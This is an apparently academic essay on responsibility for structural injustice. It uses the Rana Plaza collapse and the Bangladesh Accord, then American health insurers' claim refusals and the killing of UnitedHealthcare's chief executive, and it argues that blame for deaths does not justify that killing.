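People don't seem to need to take part in a harmful practice to have a duty to help end it. In an example Gunnemyr takes from the philosopher Maeve McKeown, parents sell teenage girls to Thai brothels, where the girls have to work off the price. Suppose a group of outsiders who have never bought sex or profited from the brothels could greatly reduce this trade with little sacrifice. They still seem to have a duty to help. Similarly, campaigners against fur farming usually don't wear fur.

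McKeown suggests that we are all connected to such practices through the world economy. That would mean I have a duty to the girls because I buy bread at a supermarket, which is an odd explanation. The explanation also fails for people outside that economy. Gunnemyr imagines scientists in a self-sufficient settlement who invent something that would make garment factories much safer. They should surely share it.

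Taking part in a harmful system does not seem sufficient to give someone a duty to reform it. A girl locked in a brothel is part of the sex trade, but it would be absurd to criticise her for not reforming it. A garment worker who could join a union may have a duty to do so, but her duty to her children may outweigh it if joining would mean losing the income that feeds them.

Gunnemyr concludes that participation seems to matter only because people who take part usually also meet some other condition. They help to cause the injustice, are to blame for it, benefit from it, have ties to its victims or are able to reduce it. This is more convincing than Young's version. Young relies heavily on people's ability to bring about change when deciding how much each must do, so it is strange that she gives it no weight when deciding who has a duty at all.

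The two accounts mostly agree about Rana Plaza, since the big brands meet several of Gunnemyr's conditions. They differ in less central cases. For example, on Gunnemyr's account, a government whose citizens buy no Bangladeshi clothes might still have to lend its engineers.

### Neglecting the duty

Young held that we should criticise people who do nothing about structural injustice but not blame them. Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected that someone who ought to take up a responsibility is guilty of wrongdoing once she lets the time for it pass.

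Smyth (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, defends Young against the charge of inconsistency. Young's kind of responsibility might apply only to what people can still do and never to what they failed to do. There would be no contradiction in this, just as there is none in "Tomorrow is Sunday" being true on Saturday and false on Sunday.

That makes Young's view consistent but unattractive, because few people would accept that a company's failure to act stops counting against it once the building collapses. Gunnemyr suggests that Young could agree with Nussbaum. A new chief executive is not to blame for the financial trouble she inherits, but she has a duty to deal with it and is to blame if she doesn't. Similarly, a brand might not have been to blame for the state of Bangladesh's factories in 2005, but by 2012 it could be blamed for having refused to help.

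Smyth objects instead that people could not use Young's model even if it is consistent. If kind-hearted homeowners are told that rising property prices, from which they benefit, have left a single mother called Sandy facing homelessness, they will probably feel guilty even if they are also told that nobody is blaming them. Criticism feels much the same as blame to the person who receives it. Nor could they easily feel compassion for Sandy without also feeling regret if they did nothing. Young's model discourages praise as well as blame, so it also seems to rule out pride in having helped. Smyth thinks the model removes the emotions that bring people together to fight injustice.

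Young can reply that guilt also makes people defensive, as Benetton's denial suggests. But in this case shame seems to have worked. Only two companies had signed the plan by the end of 2012, but about 40 had signed within a month of the collapse, while newspapers were printing photographs of the dead. The criticism may have led to more than excuses because the brands could respond by signing the plan, an option Smyth's homeowners don't have.

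### The Bangladesh Accord

The plan became the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract between clothing brands and trade unions. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories with about two million workers.

Brands had used codes of conduct and private audits for years, but the Accord bound them in ways that these did not:

1. Independent engineers inspected every factory and published what they found.
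2. Each brand paid towards the costs according to how much it bought, up to $500,000 a year.
3. Factories had to make the repairs by a deadline, and brands had to make sure that they could afford to, for example through loans or higher prices.
4. Brands had to stop buying from any factory that refused.
5. Workers could refuse to enter a building they reasonably thought was unsafe.
6. Unions could take a brand to arbitration, and national courts could enforce the result.

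These terms settle much of what Young's guides leave open. Companies with more buying power paid more, and unions represented workers on the governing committee. The Accord also made a vague shared duty definite, so a brand that neglected it could be liable in the ordinary way. In 2016 two global union federations brought cases against two brands for failing to get their suppliers to make repairs. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million.

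Engineers inspected about 1,100 factories by the autumn of 2014 and found more than 80,000 hazards, including locked exits and overloaded floors. They recommended evacuating some buildings immediately. Most factories missed their deadlines, but by 2018 they had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections. A Bangladeshi body run by brands, unions and factory owners took over the inspections in 2020, and an international agreement still binds the brands.

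### Whether the factories became safer

The absence of another disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza is weak evidence that the Accord prevented one, because such disasters are rare. If one happened every 20 years on average, there would be a 61 per cent chance of a decade without one even if the Accord had no effect.

Smaller disasters are more informative. From April 2005 to April 2013, at least six fires and collapses each killed 20 or more people in Bangladesh's clothing factories. No such disaster happened in the next ten years. At the earlier rate, we would expect seven or eight, and the probability of none would be about one in 1,800. The earlier period begins and ends with a disaster, which exaggerates the rate, but even at half that rate the probability would be only about one in 43.

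The Accord may not have been the only reason the factories became safer. The government also hired more inspectors, and Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up their own scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Its members accepted weaker legal obligations, yet it reported in 2018 that its factories had completed 93 per cent of their repairs. This casts some doubt on how much the Accord's arbitration clause mattered, though the Alliance might have done less without a stricter rival. In a randomised trial in 84 Alliance factories, the economist Laura Boudreau (2024) found that enforcing a local law on safety committees led to small improvements in safety without reducing wages or productivity.

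Factories outside both schemes remained dangerous. In 2021 a fire at a juice factory near Dhaka killed more than 50 people, many of them trapped behind a locked door. Even clothing factories inspected under the Accord had hazards that it did not cover. In 2017 a boiler exploded at one of them, killing 13 people.

The Accord also did little about prices. Mark Anner (2018) found that the prices buyers paid to Bangladeshi factories fell by about 13 per cent after the collapse. The buildings improved, but owners still faced the price pressure that had made them neglect the buildings in the first place.

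### The trials

Police arrested Sohel Rana four days after the collapse, as he was apparently trying to reach India. In 2016 a court charged him and dozens of others with murder. Appeals then delayed the trial, and the court did not start hearing witnesses until 2022. By April 2025, fewer than 100 of almost 600 witnesses had testified.

A separate corruption case concerns how the building was constructed in violation of its approved design. When the Anti-Corruption Commission filed the case in June 2014, it left Rana out because the building was in his father's name. Investigators later concluded that he had been the main person overseeing construction. According to BSS, the court charged ten people in 2017 and discharged eight others. The court was due to give judgment on 1 September 2026, but the judge reopened the case and scheduled new arguments for 6 October.

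The trial over the other factory disaster, the Tazreen fire, has moved no faster. On the fire's 14th anniversary, the court had still not finished recording testimony (Khan, 2026, *14 years on, Tazreen factory fire trial yet to finish recording testimony*).

These delays are an injustice to the families, and to any defendants who are innocent. Fortunately, reform could go ahead without verdicts. Accord engineers had already inspected hundreds of factories when the Commission filed its case, because they could check whether a pillar was overloaded without knowing who was to blame.

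### The compensation fund

Bangladeshi law at the time entitled the family of a worker killed in an accident to 100,000 taka, or about $1,300. Families did not get more through lawsuits abroad. Courts in Canada and the United States dismissed claims against brands and retailers, partly because the companies had not controlled the factories.

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, instead oversaw a fund to which companies could contribute without admitting fault. The fund paid out on more than 2,800 claims, with payments based mainly on lost earnings. Its target was $30 million, or roughly $10,000 a claim.

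Separating compensation from blame got families several times what the law would have given them, and much sooner than a trial would have. But because contributions were voluntary, the fund took until June 2015 to reach its target, and some brands that had bought from the building gave little or nothing. A better scheme would have collected the money in advance, as employers' insurance does, so that injured workers did not have to depend on companies feeling a moral duty to contribute or fearing bad publicity.

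### Sanctions meant to disrupt a structure

Guljar proposes a further response, the "transformative sanction", for cases where nobody clearly deserves punishment but doing nothing seems intolerable. This is a penalty or compulsory order justified by its power to disrupt an unjust structure, whatever its target deserves. It might force an institution to change its rules, remove executives from their posts or make those who benefit from the structure pay for reform.

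Guljar turns Young's guides into four tests, and a sanction must pass all of them. The target must be able to change the structure and must benefit from it, the people harmed must want the sanction, and the sanction must help them to organise. The tests would rule out a boycott of all Bangladeshi clothes if garment workers opposed it because they would lose their jobs. Guljar also requires published reasons, a right of appeal and regular reviews.

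The main difficulty is that desert, the principle that people should be treated as they deserve, protects people as well as condemning them. Under it, a court may not ruin a blameless person just because doing so would be useful. Guljar allows targets to appeal on the ground that they bear no responsibility or that the sanction is disproportionate, but it is hard to say what would be proportionate without some idea of fault.

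Some of Guljar's examples also depend on ordinary liability. In one, from 2013, a federal court ordered reforms to how New York's police stopped and searched people. The court did not punish individual officers, but it ordered the reforms because it had found that the police were violating the Constitution.

Where nobody has done wrong, regulation is usually a better response. A government could charge every clothing importer a small fee to pay for factory inspections. This would change the structure without treating anyone as guilty, and importers would know the cost in advance.

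### When fear of liability hides evidence

Blame and reform often help each other. Police can seize documents that a safety inspector would never see, and the threat of arbitration gave brands a reason to follow up on repairs. But expecting punishment also gives people a reason to hide dangers that reformers need to know about.

Fear of lawsuits affected the response to Rana Plaza from the start. Gap refused to sign the Accord unless it limited members' legal exposure, and helped to found the Alliance instead. In the Canadian case, the claimants argued that the retailer Loblaw had taken on a duty to the workers, partly by setting standards for its suppliers and having one of the factories audited. They lost, but if they had won on that ground alone, cautious lawyers might have told other companies to stop auditing. The law can avoid this by requiring large buyers to check their suppliers,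 so that a company gains nothing by staying ignorant.

Factory owners had a similar reason to keep inspectors out, because they could lose customers over a bad report. The Accord therefore required brands to maintain their business with Bangladesh for the first two years and help pay for repairs. Owners could then admit to a weak floor and keep their orders, but they lost those orders if they refused to repair it. Just culture in hospitals similarly treats an honest report differently from a reckless act.

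In 2020, witnesses from companies involved in the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower threatened not to answer the inquiry's questions in case their answers incriminated them. The Attorney General promised that prosecutors would not use anyone's spoken evidence to the inquiry against that person. The witnesses then gave evidence, and the public learned a great deal from it. The police chose to wait for the inquiry's final report before asking prosecutors to consider charges, so the families had to wait years longer for a decision about trials.

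That promise needed to be narrow, and it still let prosecutors use emails, contracts and what other witnesses said. A factory manager in Savar who told safety investigators why he had sent people back into a cracked building could reasonably ask for the same protection. The protection would cover his statement, but he could still be tried for giving the order.

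## A full worked case: health insurance deaths and the killing of Brian Thompson

On 4 December 2024, Luigi Mangione shot and killed Brian Thompson outside a hotel in Manhattan. Thompson was 50 and ran UnitedHealthcare, the largest health insurer in the United States. Many Americans responded by accusing health insurers of killing far more people. The Independent quoted a Columbia University professor who instead mourned the "68,000 Americans who needlessly die each year" so that insurance executives can get rich. Rashid used the same number in *America's HELL Corporations* to attack insurers for refusing care. According to *Evaluating a Sitting Senator's Healthcare Claims*, by the pseudonymous blogger Cremieux, Senator Chris Murphy went further and said that thousands of people die every day because of denied care. Even 2,000 a day would be 730,000 a year, nearly a quarter of all deaths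 in the country.

The claim to judge is that American health insurers, and their executives personally, are responsible for tens of thousands of deaths a year. People who make it usually cite a figure of 45,000 or 68,000, but neither is an estimate of deaths from refused claims.

### Where the two figures come from

The smaller figure comes from *Health insurance and mortality in US adults* (2009), by the physician Andrew Wilper and colleagues. They used a national survey that asked people aged 17 to 64 whether they had health insurance, then checked who later died. The uninsured were 80 per cent more likely to die after adjustment for age and sex, and 40 per cent more likely after further adjustment for factors such as income, education, smoking and existing health. From this, they concluded that lack of insurance was associated with as many as 44,789 deaths a year. Earlier estimates were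 18,000 and 22,000.

The 40 per cent figure has a range of 6 to 84 per cent, so by the same arithmetic the number of deaths could be from roughly 7,000 to nearly 90,000.

It is also unclear how much of the difference was caused by insurance. Adjusting for more factors halved the extra risk, and adjusting for factors the survey missed might reduce it further. Richard Kronick, using a different national survey, found that being uninsured had no effect on the risk of death once he controlled for health and behaviour. *The health conditions and the health care consumption of the uninsured* describes Kronick's result but reports higher mortality among the uninsured in its own data.

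Another comparison shows how misleading such adjustments can be. *The Association between Health Insurance and All-Cause, Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer and Cause-Specific* found that people with private insurance were about 17 per cent less likely to die than people with none, but people with public insurance were 21 per cent more likely. Public insurance probably did not cause this higher risk. Many people qualify for it because they are poor or disabled, and the adjustments evidently did not account for how ill they already were.

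The larger figure comes from the epidemiologist Alison Galvani and colleagues, in *Improving the prognosis of health care in the USA* (2020). They estimated that giving all Americans access to health care would save more than 68,000 lives and 1.73 million years of life every year, or about 25 years per person saved. They compared the existing system with one where a single public insurer replaces the private ones, as in the "Medicare for All" bill. Congress has never come close to passing that bill. The Netherlands and Switzerland cover nearly everyone through private insurers, so the gain from covering everyone does not measure the harm private insurers do.

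Deaths among the uninsured are not evidence about claim refusals, because an insurer cannot refuse a claim from somebody it does not insure. Those deaths may still be a serious reason to criticise American health policy.

### Does insurance save lives?

Three better sources of evidence largely avoid the problem of comparing people who were different to begin with. In 2008, Oregon had money for a limited number of new places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. About 90,000 people joined a waiting list, and the state drew names at random. Over about the next 16 months, roughly 0.8 per cent of those who lost the lottery died. The researchers estimated that getting coverage reduced the risk of death by about a sixth, but the margin of error was so wide that the true effect could have been a much larger reduction or an increase.

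The Oregon researchers later examined about 12,000 people and found no clear improvement in blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar among those with Medicaid. They did find less depression and far fewer ruinous medical bills. The study was much too small to show that insurance does not save lives, though sceptics often cite it as proof of that.

In a larger experiment, the US tax authority planned to write to 4.5 million households that had paid a penalty for being uninsured, telling them how to get coverage. It could afford only 3.9 million letters, so it left out the rest at random. Jacob Goldin, Ithai Lurie and Janet McCubbin (2021) found that the letters led more people to get insurance, and that there was one fewer death over two years for every 1,648 people aged 45 to 64 whose household received a letter. The letters increased coverage only slightly, so the benefit to each newly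 insured person would have to be surprisingly large to explain the fall in deaths. Chance may have inflated the estimate, but this is still the best experimental evidence that insurance saves lives.

The third source is the expansion of Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health reform. Some states expanded it and others refused, so researchers could compare them. Sarah Miller, Norman Johnson and Laura Wherry (2021) found that expansion reduced deaths among poor adults aged 55 to 64 by about 9 per cent. They estimated that states refusing expansion had about 15,600 extra deaths in this age group between 2014 and 2017.

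Angela Wyse and Bruce Meyer (2025) studied Medicaid expansion using records on 37 million low-income adults. They found that expansion raised Medicaid enrolment among these adults by 12 percentage points and reduced their death rate by 2.5 per cent. If the whole reduction came from people who gained coverage, their risk of dying fell by about 21 per cent (2.5 divided by 0.12). Wyse and Meyer estimate that expansion had saved about 27,400 lives by 2022.

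About 27 million Americans had no insurance in 2024. If three or four in every 1,000 die each year, that is 81,000 to 108,000 deaths. Wyse and Meyer's result suggests that insuring everyone would prevent roughly 17,000 to 23,000 of them. The true number could easily be lower, because many uninsured people are better off than those Wyse and Meyer studied and may gain less from coverage. But "tens of thousands" is not an absurd description of deaths from lack of insurance.

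### Deaths from refused claims

There seems to be no credible national estimate of deaths from refused claims, and even basic facts about refusals are hard to find. After the shooting, people shared a chart that gave UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate as 32 per cent. Fortune (2024) repeated the figure and said it was twice the industry average. But 10TV's *Why we can't VERIFY a chart showing UnitedHealthcare denies more claims* points out that nobody can check it, because neither the federal government nor private insurers publish comprehensive data. The insurer said it paid about 90 per cent of claims on submission.

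Even a reliable refusal rate would not show how many patients died. Insurers refuse many claims after the treatment has taken place, which leaves the patient with a bill. Refusing prior authorisation, the permission that some treatments require in advance, is more dangerous because the patient may then go without. NORC's *December Wave 2 2024 AmeriSpeak Omnibus* (2024), a survey of 1,001 adults by a research organisation at the University of Chicago, covered both. In the previous year, 15 per cent had a claim refused and 13 per cent had a problem with prior authorisation. Of the 305 people who reported an insurance problem affecting themselves, their family or their friends, 28 per cent said it had meant going without recommended care.

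The best evidence on wrongful refusals comes from Medicare Advantage, under which the government pays private insurers to cover older people. Federal inspectors checked a sample of refusals from one week in June 2019 and found that insurers should have approved 13 per cent of the refused requests for prior authorisation, because they met Medicare's rules. In 2023 these insurers refused about 3.2 million requests. If 13 per cent of those refusals were also wrong, about 400,000 requests were wrongly refused.

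To estimate the number of deaths from this, we would have to know how often a wrongful refusal is fatal. If one in 1,000 is, about 400 people died, and if one in 100 is, about 4,000 did. The lower rate seems more plausible because insurers often reverse a refusal or the patient pays, but nobody has measured the actual rate. Medicare Advantage also covers only about a tenth of Americans.

A lawsuit accuses UnitedHealthcare of using AI to refuse care to patients with these plans. The plaintiffs allege that when patients appealed, 90 per cent of the refusals were reversed. A political scientist quoted by the radio station WYSU (2024) took this as a sign of a high error rate. It may be, but few patients appeal. Many find the terminology and bureaucracy too daunting, Anchorage Daily News (2024) reports, and those who persist probably have stronger cases than most. If an insurer refuses 100 requests,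 ten patients appeal and nine win, then nine of the refusals were wrong, but the appeals don't show how many of the 90 unappealed refusals were also wrong.

Wrongful refusals have very probably killed people, because some of the patients refused needed urgent treatment. But the claim that refusals kill 68,000 people a year uses a figure for a different problem.

### From the count to the blame

The remaining steps use an invented case. Frank, who has insurance through his employer, needs a scan. His insurer wrongly refuses to pay, he cannot afford the hospital's price of $3,000, and by the time doctors find his cancer it is too late to save him. His neighbour Gloria dies of the same cancer. She never had insurance, because her state did not expand Medicaid and she earned too little to get help buying a private plan.

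The insurer's refusal was a cause of Frank's death, because he would have lived if it had approved the scan. The hospital's price was also a cause, if he could have paid $300. These causes overlap, like the bad road and the distracted drivers, so we shouldn't expect their shares to add up to 100 per cent. Gloria would have died whatever UnitedHealthcare's reviewers did.

Refusing claims saves an insurer money, which gives it a reason to keep refusing them, but it could save the same money in other ways without the deaths. If its managers had a free way to spot the refusals that would kill, they would presumably use it. Killing patients is therefore not an insurer's purpose, but managers who know that their reviewers make dangerous mistakes may still have accepted the deaths.

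Unlike "the health care system", UnitedHealthcare is a group agent, with records, policies and an appeals procedure. What its chief executive, Brian Thompson, deserved is a separate question, which depends on what he contributed, knew and could have changed. A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. Thompson took over in April 2021, so it is reasonable to ask what he decided. But the figures do not show how many of the refusals were wrong, whether anyone died as a result or what Thompson knew.

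**Shares.** Responsibility for deaths like Frank's and Gloria's extends well beyond insurers:

| Party | What it controls | What it may have to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | How carefully they review requests | Deaths from refusing care they had agreed to cover |
| Employers | Which plan their staff get | Deaths from keeping a cheap plan despite complaints about refusals |
| Legislators | Who qualifies for public insurance, and the penalties for wrongful refusals | Most preventable deaths from lack of insurance, and some from refusals |
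| Hospitals | Their prices, and how they treat people who cannot pay | Deaths of patients who stay away because of the cost |
| Voters | Who the legislators are | Little blame individually, but a duty to support reform |

Employers deserve more attention than they got after the shooting. Nearly two-thirds of workers with insurance through their jobs are in plans where the employer pays the claims and hires an insurer to run the plan, so a refusal saves the employer money. Legislators also gave insurers less reason to be careful. Under a 1974 federal law, if an employer's plan wrongly refuses treatment and the patient dies, the family can usually recover only the value of the treatment, which for Frank's family would be the price of a scan.

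**Gravity.** An insurer that refuses care under a clear contract may have done nothing wrong, even if the patient dies. Refusing necessary care because of a sloppy review is negligence. It becomes recklessness if managers learn from appeals that reviewers often get serious cases wrong, and do nothing. Legislators who turn down Medicaid expansion now have good evidence that some people will die as a result. Whether this is knowing neglect depends on how good their reasons are. Cost is a fairly weak reason, since the federal government pays 90 per cent of the cost of expansion.

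### Every health system refuses some care

Insurers reply that someone has to refuse some claims. A few days after the shooting, Andrew Witty, then chief executive of UnitedHealthcare's parent company, told staff in a leaked video that the company guards against "unsafe or unnecessary care", as Fortune reported. He was right that unnecessary operations can kill people and that paying for them raises everyone's premiums.

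Public systems refuse care too. For years, the body that decides which drugs England's National Health Service will fund rejected most of those that cost more than £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of healthy life. Spending £500,000 on a drug that gives one patient one more healthy year uses money that could have bought other people 20 healthy years at £25,000 each. Refusing to fund a drug can be the right decision even when some patients die sooner because of it. A single public insurer in the United States would have to make similar decisions.

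This is a good defence of limits, but it does not cover wrongful refusals. The federal inspectors counted refusals of care that met the rules and that the government was already paying the insurers to cover. No agreed rule sent the money saved to needier patients. England's drug decisions also apply to every patient and come with published reasons, and the officials who make them do not keep the savings.

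If insurers approved every request, premiums would rise and more people would end up like Gloria. But it would be reasonable to expect an insurer to have a specialist check any refusal that could delay cancer treatment. Some legislators have started to impose broadly similar requirements. In 2024, ten states passed laws to reduce prior authorisation, speed it up or make insurers publish more about it, according to the Anchorage Daily News.

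### What Americans told the pollsters

Between 12 and 16 December 2024, NORC asked the same 1,001 adults how much responsibility various factors had for Thompson's killing:

| | A great deal | A great deal or a moderate amount |
|---|---|---|
| The individual who committed the killing | 63% | 78% |
| Denials of coverage by health insurers | 44% | 69% |
| Profits made by health insurers | 43% | 67% |
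| Wealth or income inequality | 28% | 53% |
| Political division | 17% | 45% |

Some people took these results as a sign that Americans were excusing a murderer. But respondents rated each factor separately, so blaming insurers did not require them to blame the killer any less. Since 78 and 69 add up to 147, at least 47 per cent must have given substantial responsibility to both the killer and the denials. (The margin of error was 4.2 points. Only about 2 per cent of the people NORC originally approached ended up taking part, so the sample may also be unusual in ways that weighting cannot fix.)

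The word "responsibility" in the question was also ambiguous. Some respondents may have meant that refusals made people angry and that this anger helps to explain the shooting. That is a claim about causes, and someone can consistently make it while thinking that the murder was entirely the killer's fault.

Someone can cause anger without sharing the blame for what an angry person does. Suppose a landlord illegally evicts a family, and a stranger who reads about it burns down the landlord's office, killing a caretaker. The landlord is to blame for the eviction but not for the caretaker's death. In *Causation in the Law*, Hart and his colleague Tony Honoré observed that we usually stop tracing a harm back once we reach someone's free and deliberate decision to cause it. The landlord would share the blame for the death if he had encouraged the arson or supplied the petrol for it.

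Insurers are, at worst, in the same position as the landlord. KFF Health News reported that Mangione was not a UnitedHealthcare customer. His lawyers say he chose his target after reading other people's stories online, according to ABC News' *Luigi Mangione's defense argues for sentence no more than 25 years* (2026).

### Why blame for deaths does not license killing

Many of Mangione's supporters make a stronger claim, that the killing was justified. Suppose for the sake of argument that Thompson really was to blame for many deaths. Philosophers who write about self-defence and war generally hold that you may kill someone to protect other people only if three conditions hold:

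1. Liability: the person has lost the normal right not to be attacked, usually by being responsible for an unjust threat. (This is a special sense of the word, since somebody can be liable to pay compensation without being liable to be killed.)
2. Necessity: nothing less harmful would stop the threat.
3. Proportion: the harm prevented is great enough to justify the harm done.

A police officer who shoots a gunman during a school massacre meets all three, but killing Thompson fails at least two and probably all of them.

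Defensive liability depends on the threat a person poses now. Killing someone for past deaths is punishment, which requires a trial. If the threat is future refusals, Thompson's part in each would have been indirect, through policies that many other people wrote, approved and applied. Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* that civilians who pay taxes towards an unjust war are normally not liable to attack, because each contributes so little. A chief executive contributes far more than a taxpayer, so this condition is the most open to argument. But nobody has shown that Thompson knowingly kept a policy that was killing people, and a guess that he did would not justify shooting him.

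The killing fails the test of necessity much more clearly. The company appointed a new chief executive within two months, and its reviewers kept working in the meantime. People who say that the system kills patients should expect this, because if the incentives explain the refusals, whoever holds the job, removing one executive will not prevent them, just as sacking Daniel would not give the next driver any more time. Patients also had other, slower ways to resist, including appeals, lawsuits and the state laws passed that same year.

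Supporters can reply that the killing frightened insurers into behaving better. The day after it, Anthem, another large insurer, dropped a plan to limit how much anaesthesia it would pay for. Doctors had been campaigning against the plan for weeks, so fear may have had little to do with it. Even if fear had changed insurers' behaviour, that would not make the killing an act of defence. The officer shoots the gunman to stop him from shooting. Someone who kills one executive to frighten the others is using his death as a threat, and could have made the same threat by killing someone who bore no responsibility.

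Whether the killing was proportionate depends on how many lives it could be expected to save, and on this evidence that number is about zero. The 68,000 figure is irrelevant here, even if accurate, because shooting an insurance executive does not give anyone insurance. The argument would also justify too much, since it would extend to legislators, who probably have more responsibility than insurers for deaths from lack of coverage, and to the voters who elected them.

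These conditions do not rule out every killing of a powerful person. When German officers tried to blow up Hitler in 1944, he was ordering mass murder, he had left no courts or elections that could stop him, and his death might have ended the war. None of that is true of an insurance company's chief executive, however bad the company.

One can condemn both the insurers and the murder. An essay republished by PNHP, a group of American doctors who campaign for a single public insurer, blames the public's reaction on a history of "socially sanctioned death". It also rejects both celebration of Thompson's death and indifference to it.

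### The criminal case

On 14 August 2026, Mangione pleaded guilty in federal court to two counts of stalking resulting in death. He admitted shooting Thompson and told the court, "I knew what I was doing was illegal" (Miller, 2026, *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month*). He had also posed as an investor to find out about the conference Thompson was due to attend. These facts are strong evidence that he had the control and knowledge that blame requires.

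Gibbs (2026), in *Luigi Mangione faces deadline exactly two years after Brian Thompson shot*, reports that Judge Margaret Garnett dismissed the federal murder charge against Mangione in January 2026, which ruled out the death penalty. She is due to sentence him on 18 December. The maximum sentence is life, and the advisory guidelines recommend roughly 24 to 30 years.

On 5 December Mangione's lawyers asked for a sentence of no more than 25 years. They described constant pain from a back injury and its psychological effects, which they said provide context for the murder but do not excuse it, ABC News reports. His sister wrote to the judge that she believes he has mental health conditions. If the judge accepts that pain or illness impaired Mangione's judgement, that could reduce the blame he deserves. The conduct of insurers he had never dealt with is a much weaker ground for leniency. Supporters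 have donated more than $1.5 million to his defence (WNYC, *Mangione pleads guilty in federal court, leaving fate of state trial uncertain*, 2026), and many regard him as a vigilante. Mangione has now apologised and said he is "not a hero" (Associated Press, in Arab News, *Luigi Mangione says he's 'not a hero,' apologizes for killing UnitedHealthcare CEO*, 2026).

New York State is prosecuting Mangione separately for second-degree murder and weapons offences, after a judge threw out its terrorism charges. The trial was due to start in September, but the judge, Gregory Carro, postponed it indefinitely after the federal plea. Mangione's lawyers want him to dismiss the case because New York law restricts second prosecutions for the same act. Prosecutors replied in October that the state charges are for different crimes (Max, 2026, *Manhattan DA argues judge shouldn't dismiss state charges against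 Luigi Mangione*). The next hearing is on 10 December. Robert Mintz, a former federal prosecutor quoted by Miller, expects Carro to drop some of the charges but keep the murder charge.
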